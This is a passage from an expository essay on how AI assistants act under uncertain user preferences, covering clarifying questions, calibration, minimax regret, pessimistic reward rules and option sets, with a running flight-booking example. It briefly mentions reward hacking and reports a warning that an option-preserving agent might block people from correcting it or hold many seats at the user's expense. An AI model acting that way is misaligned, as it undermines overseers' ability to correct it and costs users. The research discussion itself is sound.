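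*Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested how well ordinary language models predict real users' next "likes" in Luxembourgish data. A model with 8 billion parameters was right 54% of the time, while following the proportions in each user's own history was right 59% of the time. The model's Brier score was 0.29, worse than always predicting 0.5. Its average confidence was 0.72 when it was wrong and 0.75 when it was right, so an assistant could hardly use these numbers to decide when to ask. The model was small and had no special training, and the data were noisy and in a language it may not know well, so the result is weak evidence about the best current systems.

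*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) had models give a probability for every candidate destination, based on a departure airport and a description of the traveller. An assistant could use these probabilities as a starting belief. But the study examines whether they are stable and consistent, and doesn't compare them with where such travellers go.

Simulated users let researchers compare a model's belief with the correct one. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues used a flight task with hidden weights on departure time, duration, stops and price. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the user preferred. Because the researchers knew every possible set of weights, they could calculate the ideal belief after each round and the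 recommendation it implied.

Without extra training, Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendation about a third of the time, no better than chance. Agreement rose to 69% after training on the users' true choices and to 84% after training on the ideal assistant's recommendations. A plausible reason is that the users' early choices depend partly on preference weights that the evidence hasn't yet revealed, which makes them harder to learn from than the best guess the evidence supports. Training on the ideal assistant's recommendations also brought the model's uncertainty closer to the ideal assistant's, with a correlation of 0.61 compared with 0.30 for training on true choices. Both trained models still favoured their chosen flight more strongly than the ideal assistant did.

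Making models larger may not be enough to remove that tendency. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open models on similar problems, including working out a user's type from a series of film ratings. Larger models identified the types more accurately, but when they estimated the bias of a coin, their estimates sometimes moved further towards the extremes than the evidence justified.

Even with perfect updating, learning one person's tastes takes many comparisons. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) simulated a platform that was given the distribution of tastes across its users and applied Bayes' rule correctly after every comparison. Ten comparisons closed only 29% of the gap between serving the average user and serving an individual whose tastes are known. An assistant should therefore have an unusually good reason, such as a direct answer from the traveller,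 to claim to be nearly certain about someone after five bookings.

A system also has to act on what it believes. In the flight task, the researchers found more information about the user's preferences inside the model trained on true choices than its recommendations used. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found a similar gap in factual questions. When the penalty for wrong answers rose, the models' stated confidence stayed about as well calibrated, but the models failed to use it to decide when to abstain.

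## Acting on the best guess, and why models do it by default

Language models often pick one reading of a request and answer it, even when they can identify others. For example, a model may judge that the traveller could want either kind of flight and still book flight A without mentioning the alternative. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on how the model commits.

### Silent guesses, stated assumptions and drafts

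An assistant commits silently if it writes "I've booked flight A" and nothing more. It commits with a stated assumption if it adds "because it was the cheapest, though it has a stop". It can also offer a draft, such as an itinerary with flight A that it will book only after the traveller reviews it.

The earlier calculation for bookings that the traveller can cancel assumed that they would notice any mistake. Suppose instead that they notice a wrong booking in time with probability d, and that correcting it costs them 1. With H1 at 0.6, booking A at once is worth

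$$0.6 \times 10 + 0.4\,\big[9d + 2(1-d)\big] = 6.8 + 2.8d$$

Asking first is worth 9, so booking first is better only if d, the chance that the traveller is alerted to the stop, is above about 0.79. Booking with a bare confirmation is worth 7.5 if the confirmation would alert one traveller in four. The same booking is worth 9.3 if the assistant mentions the stop and that would alert nine in ten.

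The extra sentence adds less to the value of the booking as the assistant becomes surer of H1, falling from 1.8 when H1 has a probability of 0.6 to 0.2 when the probability is 0.95. Silent commitment is therefore reasonable when one hypothesis is much more likely than the others, or when the user would spot and undo a mistake without help. Listing every assumption, down to the seat and the meal, would also make the one about the stop easier to miss.

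A stated assumption helps only if the traveller can still act on it. If the fare is non-refundable, the assistant has to mention the stop before booking, either by asking a question or by offering a draft.

A draft is most useful when the user couldn't answer the question in the abstract. The boot shopper whom Saracay and colleagues describe has no opinion about lug depth but might reject a boot on sight. Someone who receives a draft report can react at once to its length, tone and structure, which the assistant might otherwise need several questions to settle. They may also object to something the assistant never thought to ask about. The drawback is that the user has to check the draft. An itinerary takes a minute to read, but forty pages written on a wrong assumption can waste an afternoon, so an outline makes a better draft for long work.

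### Recognising ambiguity and answering anyway

Su and Cardie tested whether ten models notice ambiguity. Six were OpenAI models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, two were versions of Claude 3.5 and two of Qwen2.5. The test used 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of real search questions that annotators have checked for multiple readings. Of these, 575 were ambiguous. The models answered the questions and, in a separate test, judged whether each one was ambiguous. Another model checked each answer for clarifying questions and refusals.

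Most of the models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them. When they had to answer the same questions, between 80% and 95% of responses contained only an answer, with no mention of the ambiguity. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on no more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

The true gap is probably somewhat smaller than the measured one. The models called many clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would recognise 100% of the ambiguous ones. The researchers also told the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged clarifying questions. Still, neither point seems enough to explain a rate of 5%.

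Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them even less likely to ask. The passages raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55%, but they didn't help the models recognise ambiguity. Su and Cardie suggest that models treat supporting text as a sign that a question is answerable. A travel assistant could make the same mistake after a thorough search of the timetable, which would provide flight details but not the traveller's preferences.

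### What happens after a wrong guess

Dutta and colleagues found that two more recent models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also usually tried to answer in the first turn when they weren't told that the queries were ambiguous. The researchers then followed each conversation to see what it took to correct a wrong guess.

For this they built a simulated user with a short list of preferences, just enough to single out one reading of the query. If the query is how many goals Ronaldo scored, for example, the list settles whether the user means Cristiano Ronaldo or the Brazilian Ronaldo Nazário. When the model's answer conflicts with a preference, the simulated user states that preference. When the model asks about a preference on the list, the user reveals it. If the model asks about anything else, the user tells it to use its best judgment. The conversation ends when an answer fits the whole list,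 or after ten turns.

Dutta and colleagues count three signs of a dissatisfied user. A wrong assumption is a preference that the user had to supply because the model got it wrong without asking. A repeated clarification is a question about something the model has already asked or the user has already settled. An irrelevant clarification is a question about something that isn't on the user's list, and it counts for

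$$\frac{1}{I^{\,1 - r/n}}$$

where I is the number of sensible readings, n is the number of preferences on the list and r is how many of them are settled. With four readings and two preferences, an irrelevant question counts as a quarter at the start, a half after one preference is settled and a full point after both are. A model can therefore explore a little early on, when it has more reason to.

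The researchers compared several prompts for GPT-5.4. These are the results on AmbigQA, with averages per conversation.

| Measure | No instruction about ambiguity | Told always to clarify | Prompt revised from past mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 63.5% | 59.8% | 64.7% |
| Turns | 1.90 | 4.20 | 2.10 |
| Wrong assumptions | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Repeated clarifications | 0.12 | 1.83 | 0.15 |
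| Irrelevant clarifications, weighted | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.11 |
| Conversations with none of these faults | 31.8% | 24.6% | 39.5% |

Guessing did as well as asking here because the user corrected the wrong guesses. Without any instruction, GPT-5.4 reached the correct answer in 63.5% of conversations, but only 31.8% were free of faults. So in at least half of the successful conversations, the user first had to correct an assumption or deal with a needless question.

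Always clarifying removed about two-thirds of the wrong assumptions but added roughly four turns for each one it prevented. Many of those turns were wasted. For instance, after the user explained that a "why" question was about capability and not motivation, the model might ask which kind of capability, then ask about finer and finer distinctions. In a chart-drawing test, where the possible misunderstandings were more limited, preventing a wrong assumption took only about one extra turn, so an instruction to always ask is much easier to justify for tasks like that.

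The revised prompt did better than either extreme, with the highest share of fault-free conversations in all three tests. However, the researchers based it on recurring mistakes that an automated review found in 600 earlier conversations from the same tests. The prompt tells the model to ask about all the open points at once, treat each answer as final and not assume the best-known reading.

The instruction about the best-known reading addresses a common type of wrong guess. Models tended to assume people meant the American version of something instead of the British one, or the film instead of the radio programme. For the same query, whether a conversation went smoothly depended heavily on which reading the simulated user had in mind. A model that guesses works well for people who want the usual thing, but anyone who wants something else has to keep correcting it.

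Like the simulated user in the REVOIR tests, this one checked every answer, so real people would catch fewer mistakes. On AmbigQA, the prompt told GPT-5.4 to state its assumptions, so a real person would have had a fair chance of noticing a wrong one. But in the database and chart tests, the prompt forbade explanations. The simulated user still caught the mistakes, but a manager who asked for the most senior employees would have little reason to suspect that the assistant had sorted them by age.

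If users overlooked half of the model's wrong assumptions on AmbigQA, accuracy without instructions could fall from 63.5% to around 48%. Accuracy would fall less if the model always asked for clarification, because users would have fewer assumptions to catch. Every query in the test was ambiguous, so the results don't show how often each prompt would lead a model to question a clear request.

### Why training favours an answer

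A likely reason models guess is how developers collect ratings. In a common method, a rater reads a conversation and ranks several possible next replies without seeing what would have happened after each one. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, argue that this puts questions at a disadvantage, because a complete answer based on a guess looks more useful than a question that hasn't yet led to anything.

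If six of ten raters judging replies to the traveller's request want the cheap flight and four want the non-stop one, booking flight A satisfies six. Asking about price and stops satisfies nobody yet, so it may well lose to the booking. If the raters could answer the question and see the resulting booking, all ten would get the flight they wanted.

Su and Cardie explain their results similarly. If raters don't reward a model for pointing out ambiguity, the model learns not to mention it, even though it can still identify ambiguity when asked. This explanation fits the evidence, but neither paper traced a commercial model's behaviour to its ratings. Zhang and colleagues present their account as speculation, though they did test whether changing the ratings changes the questions a model asks.

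### Scoring a question by the answer it leads to

In their method, several simulated users ask the same ambiguous question, each with a different answer in mind. The model proposes some clarifying questions and one direct answer. Each simulated user replies to each clarifying question according to what they meant, and the model then gives a final answer. A clarifying question receives the score

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]$$

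where k is the number of users, y_i is the answer that user i wanted and ŷ_i is the one they got. The score is simply the share of users who ended up with the right answer. A direct answer gets a score in the same way, except that everybody receives the same one. In the flight example, booking A would score 0.6 and a question that led to the right booking every time would score 1. If the two tie, the direct answer wins, so the model has no reason to ask when it could already have satisfied everyone.

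The researchers used these scores to train three small models to prefer the better reply in each pair. For comparison, they trained the models with a reward model that had learned from 3.8 million ratings of single replies. The table gives F1 scores on AmbigQA. F1 combines the share of expected answers a model found with the share of its answers that were right.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
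|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| The same, plus scores for the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| The same, plus scores for the later answers | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Scoring the later answers improved all three models by 5 to 7 points over imitation, while scoring the question alone helped one and made little difference to the other two. This is good evidence that rating single replies is a poor way to identify useful questions, though the models were small and had not had ordinary chatbot training.

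Some of the benefit of asking may come from the simulated users, who knew the answer they were supposed to want. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but the remaining replies could still hint at it. This might help explain why asking also improved results on questions with only one reading, where Llama 2's score rose from 25.4 to 38.3.

The method was less successful at teaching models when to ask. When free to choose, Llama 2 asked on 56% of questions and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when it asked on a random 56%. A separate classifier was better at identifying which questions people considered ambiguous, with 59% accuracy against 54%, but using it to decide when to ask scored slightly lower, at 23.9. Asking doesn't always help with an ambiguous question, because the model may not know the answer to any of the readings.

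The tie-breaking rule also gives almost no weight to the user's time. If a question helps one user in a hundred and harms nobody, it beats a direct answer, even though the other ninety-nine have to reply and gain nothing from it. CollabLLM, covered in a later section, also scores replies by their effects on simulated later turns.

### Training a model to weigh the cost

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, include the price in the reward. Their assistant can give one answer, list several or ask a question first, and it receives

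$$R = \text{accuracy} - \alpha n - \beta w$$

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100, n is the number of questions and w is the number of words in the final answer. The prompt gives the model α and β, the prices of a question and of a word. Suppose a question would raise expected accuracy from 60 to 75. The model should ask if α is 2, but not if it is 20. This is essentially the value-of-information rule, except that the model learns from experience when a question is worth its price and doesn't calculate it each time.

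Training has to avoid rewarding lucky guesses. If a simulated traveller wants the cheap flight, an assistant that books A without asking gets full marks, and no conversation that includes a question can score higher if questions lower the score. A model that imitated its most successful conversations would therefore learn to guess. To prevent this, Berant and colleagues average the reward for each course of action over all the possible readings, choose the best course, and then select good conversations that followed it. They train the model on those conversations, have it produce new ones, and repeat the process three times.

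They trained Gemma 2 9B on AmbigQA and on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial documents. The table shows the average reward on ambiguous questions across nine combinations of penalties.

| Approach | AmbigQA | PACIFIC |
|---|---|---|
| Given the prices and examples in a prompt | −34.5 | 11.5 |
| Always gives one answer | 1.3 | 42.4 |
| Always asks once, then answers | −9.6 | 45.5 |
| Trained to use the prices | 6.6 | 54.3 |
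| Best choices in hindsight, an approximate limit | 15.8 | 65.2 |

The prompted model did much worse than one that never asked for clarification. On AmbigQA it asked a clarifying question about two-thirds of the time, whether or not the original question was ambiguous, and it often gave long lists of answers regardless of the penalty per word. Flawed ratings are therefore not the only reason models answer directly. Guessing may be the better policy until a model can tell which questions are worth asking.

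Larger models had similar trouble adjusting to the penalties. When the penalty for asking a question rose from 0 to 20, Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, increasing from 24% to 50% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash correctly asked less often, dropping from 34% to 22%, but it gave so many lists of answers that its reward was still negative on ambiguous questions.

The trained Gemma model learned roughly how often to ask at each penalty for asking. It asked less as the penalty rose, including at levels it hadn't seen in training, but was less reliable at choosing which questions to stop asking. When a higher penalty changed whether the model should ask about a query, it made the right change 45% of the time on AmbigQA and 62% on PACIFIC.

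This training treats every reading as equally likely, so it doesn't teach the assistant to act on unequal probabilities, such as 0.6 for one reading and 0.4 for another. As in the earlier value-of-information tests, someone also has to set the penalties. Berant and colleagues leave learning these from users to future work.

### Separating the decision from the writing

When one model both decides whether to ask a question and writes it, it can be hard to tell during training which part went wrong. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (Khebour and Krishnaswamy, 2026) studies this problem with shopping conversations in which a customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" in a room full of jackets. The assistant gets 1 point for picking the right item and loses 1 for picking the wrong one. It also loses 0.1 for each question it asks and can ask at most three.

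With two jackets left, guessing at random is worth 0 on average, while asking a question that separates them is worth 0.9. Asking is clearly right as long as an available question can separate the remaining items.

Qwen2.5-7B, without extra training or a description of the task, asked a question in 52% of the conversations where none was needed and failed to ask in 74% of those where one was needed. Most of its questions were offers, such as to add the item to the cart. Its average reward was 0.486, compared with 0.584 for a version told to always answer immediately.

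Khebour and Krishnaswamy first trained the model to imitate a program that knew the right item and asked the best question at each step. Their method, BACE, then stops training this model and has it write both a question and an answer at every turn. A small added component, the only part still being trained, tracks which items the customer could still mean, estimates the reward from each reply and picks one. Before the main training, the researchers played out both options from the same points in 150 conversations, so the component could compare the results of asking and answering.

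| Method | Average reward | Stopped at the right time and picked correctly, two questions needed | The same, three or more needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.938 | 86% | 48% |
| GRPO | 0.926 | 66% | 25% |
| ArCHer | 0.918 | 62% | 20% |
| BACE | 0.940 | 85% | 56% |

Two general reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and ArCHer, both made the imitation model slightly worse. GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a useless question gets as much credit as a useful one if the conversation ends well. In one of the five GRPO runs, the model largely stopped asking second questions.

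BACE avoided this, but it barely improved on imitation overall. More than 99% of its decisions followed one rule that a programmer could have written in one line, which was to ask while more than one item remained possible. The result matters mainly because the component learned the rule from rewards. This is useful because a developer may know how a conversation turned out without knowing the best question at every step.

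The task was also unusually easy. The assistant received a list of every item the customer could mean, with only one item on it when no question was needed. The simulated customer always answered exactly. With the flights, the assistant would have to come up with H1 and H2 itself, and the traveller might answer that it depends on the price. *Asking What Matters* addresses another part of the problem by rewarding questions in software projects about information that affects the result and that users can realistically provide.

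### What developers tell their models

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, came out in May 2024. It included the default "Ask clarifying questions when necessary", as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recorded in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By February 2025, this had become "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", according to his *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Under the newer wording, a model can act on a guess and tell the user what it assumed, instead of guessing silently.

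Written guidance doesn't guarantee that a model will ask. GPT-4.1 came out after both versions of OpenAI's guidance, yet it almost never asked in Su and Cardie's tests. Those tests used trivia questions with several readings, though, and OpenAI may not have had such questions in mind.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) also told models that take actions to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask as appropriate. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and finds that the assistant has deleted all the files. A model following this advice could sort the files into folders without asking, since almost any reading of the request allows that and the user can move them back, but it should ask before deleting anything.

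The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment where instructions don't cover a situation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) that OpenAI acknowledges its models don't yet fully follow the document and is exploring new training methods.

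OpenAI's Model Spec has a new subsection on how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to infer what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). This could spare users some questions. If the traveller mentioned last month that changing planes is hard on a bad knee, the assistant has good reason to book flight B and say why.

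## Hedging: one compromise or several options

Without a clue such as the traveller's bad knee, the assistant can still avoid relying on a single guess about what the traveller prefers. It can book flight C as a compromise, or show the traveller flights A and B. The compromise works even if the traveller can't reply in time, whereas with the two options the traveller has to read them and choose well.

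### The smallest worst-case regret

The earlier case for booking C depended on the assistant being very unsure which hypothesis was true. A rule called minimax regret arrives at C without using probabilities. It finds each flight's largest regret under any hypothesis and picks the flight for which that figure is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_\theta \big[\max_{a'} U(\theta, a') - U(\theta, a)\big]$$

| Flight | Regret if H1 is true | Regret if H2 is true | Largest regret |
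|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the assistant books C, the traveller ends up at most 3 short of the best flight. Viappiani and Boutilier point out that such guarantees are useful when a system has no reliable probabilities. The assistant only needs a list of the hypotheses that fit the feedback, and each answer rules some out. A truthful answer can't raise the smallest worst-case regret, so the assistant can keep asking until it is low enough.

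The rule works badly when users give mistaken answers. If a traveller who hates stops misreads a question and answers "price", the assistant rules out H2, books A and calculates a worst-case regret of 0, although the true regret is 8. An assistant that worked with probabilities would have kept some doubt about the answer.

A more basic objection is that the rule doesn't depend on how likely each hypothesis is. If H1 has a probability of 0.95, flight A has an expected utility of 9.6 and C still has 7, yet minimax regret selects C, as it would even if the probability were 0.999.

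Far-fetched hypotheses can also change the decision. Suppose somebody adds H3, under which the traveller refuses to fly with C's airline but would be equally happy with A or B. Under H3, flight C is worth 0 and the others are worth 10, so C's largest regret rises to 10 and the rule switches to A or B. This happens even if only one traveller in a million fits H3. Somebody therefore has to judge which hypotheses are likely enough to include, so the rule still uses probabilities, reduced to a yes or no for each hypothesis.

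### Pessimism about uncertain rewards

Between expected utility and a pure worst case there is a range of more or less cautious rules, which developers use when training chatbots. A chatbot that learns to please a reward model may find replies that the model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking. One remedy is to lower a reply's reward when the system is unsure of it. With an ensemble of reward models, a developer can average the scores, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of their variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all these rules are limits or approximations of one formula:

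$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Here r is the uncertain reward, and a smaller β means more pessimism. (This β is unrelated to how consistently a person chooses.) The formula describes an imaginary adversary who shifts probability towards bad outcomes, with a penalty of β per unit of departure from the system's own probabilities.

Suppose H1 has a probability of 0.8, so flight A has an expected utility of 8.4. With β = 5, the adversary lowers the probability of H1 to about 0.45, which reduces A's expected utility to 5.6. The penalty for this change adds 1.5, so A's score is 7.1. Flight C always scores 7 because its utility is the same under both hypotheses.

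| β | Adjusted value of A | Flight chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 8.4 (the average) | A |
| 10 | 7.8 | A |
| 5 | 7.1 | A |
| 2 | 5.1 | C |
| Close to 0 | 2 (the worst case) | C |

The variance rule calculates the adjusted value by subtracting the variance divided by 2β from the average. This is exact if the uncertainty follows a bell curve and a reasonable approximation when β is large. For flight A with β = 10, it gives 7.9 instead of 7.8. With β = 0.5 it gives −1.8, although A is never worth less than 2. Hahami and colleagues warn of this flaw but still recommend the rule as a default for small ensembles, because anything more detailed than a variance is hard to estimate from so few models. Even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71% with five models.

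The paper is purely theoretical. It cites earlier experiments in which taking the lowest score sometimes did worse than averaging, because the ensemble was too small or its members were too similar. It also stresses that pessimism helps only if the stated uncertainty is well calibrated.

I would be cautious about using pessimism for open preferences. It is meant to guard against errors in the reward model, but scores can also be uncertain because people want different things. If most users love jokes and some hate them, a pessimistic system will probably drop the jokes for everyone. That protects the minority, but a system that could find out who likes jokes would do better.

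Assuming the worst is also different from minimising regret. Suppose that one day every flight suits an H2 traveller badly, with A worth 0, B worth 2 and C worth 1, while the values under H1 stay the same. An assistant that considers only the worst outcome would book B, which is worth 2 under either hypothesis. Under minimax regret, it would book A, which is at most 2 worse than the best available flight, while B could be 8 worse. A seems the better choice, since no flight will please an H2 traveller that day.

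### Keeping options open

Some compromises are actions that the assistant can change later. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study "delayed-specification" assistance games, in which the person reveals the true reward function only after a delay. They compare the assistant to a driver without a passenger, who does well to wait within easy reach of many likely customers.

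Turner and colleagues prove that the best policy before the person speaks balances two quantities. One is the reward the assistant expects to collect in the meantime, averaged over the hypotheses. The other is how well it will be able to pursue whichever reward turns out to be the true one. If the chance of finding out is the same at every step, call it q, the assistant can act as if the reward in each state s were

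$$R'(s) = (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}[R(s)] + q\,\mathbb{E}[V_R^*(s)]$$

where V* is the best long-run value the assistant can reach from that state once it knows R. The assistant also discounts later rewards more heavily, because it may find out the truth before they arrive. This turns a problem that is usually very hard to solve into an ordinary Markov decision process.

A changeable ticket involves the same trade-off. Suppose the assistant has to book now, and there is a chance q that the traveller will say tonight whether price or stops matter more. A changeable ticket on flight C takes 1 off the value of whichever flight the traveller ends up on. If the traveller speaks up, the assistant switches to the right flight, for a value of 9. Otherwise the traveller stays on C, for a value of 6. The changeable ticket is therefore worth

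$$(1-q) \times 6 + q \times 9 = 6 + 3q$$

An ordinary ticket on C is worth 7, so flexibility is worth paying for when q is above one third.

The researchers also tested whether their measure identifies cautious behaviour in two small grid worlds. In one, an agent on its way to a goal could push a crate into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. In the other, the agent could bump into a person walking back and forth. They compared an agent trained only to reach the goal with one that also lost reward for changing its ability to pursue 20 other randomly chosen goals. They scored each agent as if, after ten steps, it learned the true reward function and acted on it perfectly.

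Across 1,000 random reward functions, the cautious agent scored higher 78% of the time in the crate world but only 49% of the time in the other, and the researchers don't know why the results differed. A test with opposite preferences was more convincing, because it showed that waiting had left the cautious agent able to do well under either one. The agent led by 472 and 495 points in the two worlds when the true reward penalised the side effect, and trailed by only 2 and 20 when the true reward favoured it.

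An agent that keeps its own options open doesn't necessarily keep the user's options open. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent might even prevent people from correcting it so that it can keep pursuing its current objective. A more mundane example is a travel assistant that holds seats on six flights at the traveller's expense.

### When a compromise pleases nobody

Compromise does well in the flight example because C is worth 7 out of 10 to both kinds of traveller. Suppose instead that C is worth 4 to both, perhaps because it costs too much for one and stops too often for the other. Tossing a coin to choose between A and B would be worth 6 on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Whatever the assistant believes, at least one of A and B has an expected utility of 6 or more, so C can't be the best choice.

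Minimax regret would still select Flight C, which now has a regret of 6 under either hypothesis, less than the 8 possible with A or B. The rule selects C as long as C is worth more than 2. An assistant that uses this rule should at least check that the compromise beats a random choice between the extremes.

Compromises fail in this way when people need all of something or none of it. If a flight exceeds a traveller's fixed budget, halving the excess doesn't help. A reply that switches between formal and casual language is likely to annoy people who wanted just one of them. In other cases, no compromise exists. If someone asks for a table of "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget limit applies either to both genres or only to the thrillers.

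The assistant also learns little from a compromise. If the traveller is equally satisfied with C under H1 and H2, their reaction doesn't show which hypothesis is true, whereas a choice between A and B would have. The assistant then faces the same uncertainty on the next trip.

### What a set of options is worth

Viappiani and Boutilier value an option set by what the user is expected to pick from it. If people always pick their favourite, the value of a set S is

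$$EUS(S) = \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,\max_{a \in S} U(\theta, a)$$

where EUS stands for expected utility of selection. With a probability of 0.6 for H1, the sets of flights compare as follows.

| Set | Pick if H1 is true | Pick if H2 is true | Expected utility of the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, worth 10 | B, worth 10 | 10 |
| A and C | A, worth 10 | C, worth 7 | 8.8 |
| B and C | C, worth 7 | B, worth 10 | 8.2 |
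| A, B and C | A, worth 10 | B, worth 10 | 10 |

The best pair of flights to show includes B, which has the lowest expected utility, and leaves out C, which has the highest. Showing the top two by expected utility, C (7) and A (6.8), gives a set worth 8.8, which is less than the best pair. A good set includes an excellent flight for each likely kind of traveller, whereas a good single booking has to be tolerable for all of them. Showing the highest-ranked flights would be the best policy only if people picked from the list at random.

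The gap is wider in a laptop example. Half the customers are video editors who care only about speed, and half are business travellers who care only about battery life. There are two moderate laptops and two extreme ones, and in each pair one laptop is better on speed and the other on battery life. Each moderate laptop scores 0.6 on its better feature and 0.5 on the other, while each extreme laptop scores 1 and 0.05. A moderate laptop is the better single recommendation, with an average score of 0.55 against 0.525. When a pair is offered, each customer can choose the laptop that suits them, so the moderate pair is worth 0.6 and the extreme pair is worth 1.

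The same reversal occurs with minimax regret. In another example with five items, the safest single item has a worst-case regret of 0.5. The safest pair has a worst-case regret of 0.07, although its two items have regrets of 0.65 and 0.75 on their own.

The options in a set should therefore differ in the ways that the possible users differ. Ten flights on ten airlines offer little useful variety if only the user's preferences on price and stops are still uncertain.

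### The best set is also the best choice question

Offering a user several flights also asks which one they prefer. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that, for a single round, if people pick their favourite, the best set of k options to recommend is also the best question that asks the user to choose among k options. Recommending good flights therefore doesn't conflict with asking an informative question in that round.

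A set's value as a question is the expected utility of the best booking after the user picks from it, and that booking may be a flight outside the set. This value is at least the set's value as a recommendation, because the assistant can always book what the user picked.

Flights A and C help explain why the best sets coincide. Under H1 the traveller picks A, so the assistant books A, worth 10. Under H2 the traveller picks C, from which the assistant infers that H2 is true and books B, also worth 10. The pair is therefore worth 10 as a question but only 8.8 as a recommendation.

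We can replace each flight in the pair with the one the assistant would book if the traveller picked it, which keeps A and replaces C with B. The new pair is worth 10 as a recommendation, because the traveller can directly choose the flight the assistant would have booked for them. The same replacement works on any set, and recommending the new set is always worth at least as much as asking about the original. So no question can be worth more than the best recommendation set, because replacing that question's options would then produce an even better recommendation set.

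The theorem doesn't imply that every good question is a good recommendation. A and C are as informative as A and B, but a traveller who picks C and closes the app has settled for a 7. Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, conclude that a system can let users decide when to stop. It doesn't have to finish asking questions before it starts recommending, since the best set is both a question and a recommendation.

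The assistant also does not need to invent flights for a single choice question. If a set contains an imaginary flight, the replacement step turns it into a set of real flights that is at least as good. Invented pairs may still help the assistant learn about later trips, but for the current booking it can ask about flights that are on sale. This is useful because behavioural scientists often criticise questions about hypothetical products.

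The theorem also saves computing time. In one test with 506 options, finding the best question directly took two weeks, and finding the best recommendation set took two days. A greedy method, which repeatedly adds the option that most increases the set's value, took about a second. With the flights, it would choose C, then add A, and end with a value of 8.8. Applying the replacement step repeatedly took a twentieth of a second in the same test, and with the flights it immediately changes A and C to A and B. Repeated replacement isn't guaranteed to find the best set, but it usually came close in simulations.

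### When people pick the wrong option

People sometimes misread a list or click on the wrong line. Suppose the traveller picks each wrong option 5% of the time. Offering flights A and B is then worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 2 = 9.6. Adding C lowers the value to 9.45, because C is nobody's favourite and the traveller might pick it by mistake. With this kind of error, the theorem still holds if it refers to sets of at most k options, since a shorter list may be better.

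If people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as in the Boltzmann model, the theorem is only approximately true. The best set to recommend may then be slightly worse than the best question. The difference is small because people mostly confuse options that are almost equally good. With a consistency of 1 in that model, a traveller would confuse A and B about once in 3,000 choices. At that consistency, the average loss from choosing between two options is largest when their values differ by about 1.3. The person then picks wrongly 22% of the time and loses 0.28 on average. For ten options, the largest possible average loss is about 1.1.

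These figures don't apply to someone who always takes the first flight on the list, because that person will make serious mistakes as readily as trivial ones.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem treats every set of k options as equally easy to use. Suppose reading about flights A and B reduces the value of the result by 0.5, and asking about price and stops reduces it by 1. Showing the flights is then worth 9.5 and asking is worth 9. If the flights have long fare conditions and comparing them reduces the value by 2, showing them is worth only 8, so asking is better. The calculation also doesn't determine how large k should be, because adding an option never lowers the value of a set when mistakes and reading effort are left out.

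The comparison also covers only questions of the form "Which of these do you prefer?" Suppose four hypotheses about a traveller's preferences are equally likely, and under each one a different flight is worth 10 and all the others are worth 2. The best pair of flights is worth 6, whether it is offered as a recommendation or a question, because half of all travellers won't find the flight they want in the pair. Asking "What matters most to you about a flight?" could lead to a booking worth 10 after one short answer. Showing all four flights would also lead to a booking worth 10, but the traveller would need longer to read them.

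Finally, the theorem covers only one step ahead, so it may not account for a set that is a poor recommendation now but makes the next question more useful.

Repeating the one-step choice can still work well. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) applies it to people whom an automated system has turned down, for instance for a loan. Its system, PEAR, suggests plans that would reverse the decision, such as reducing monthly expenses or getting a further degree. The effort varies from person to person. Someone with high medical bills can't easily cut their expenses, and the bank's records may not show why. In each round PEAR shows the person a few plans, typically two to four, and uses their choice to update its estimate of how hard each action would be for them. After a handful of rounds, its plans take up to 50% less effort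 than those of systems that assume the same effort for everyone.

### Option sets from language models

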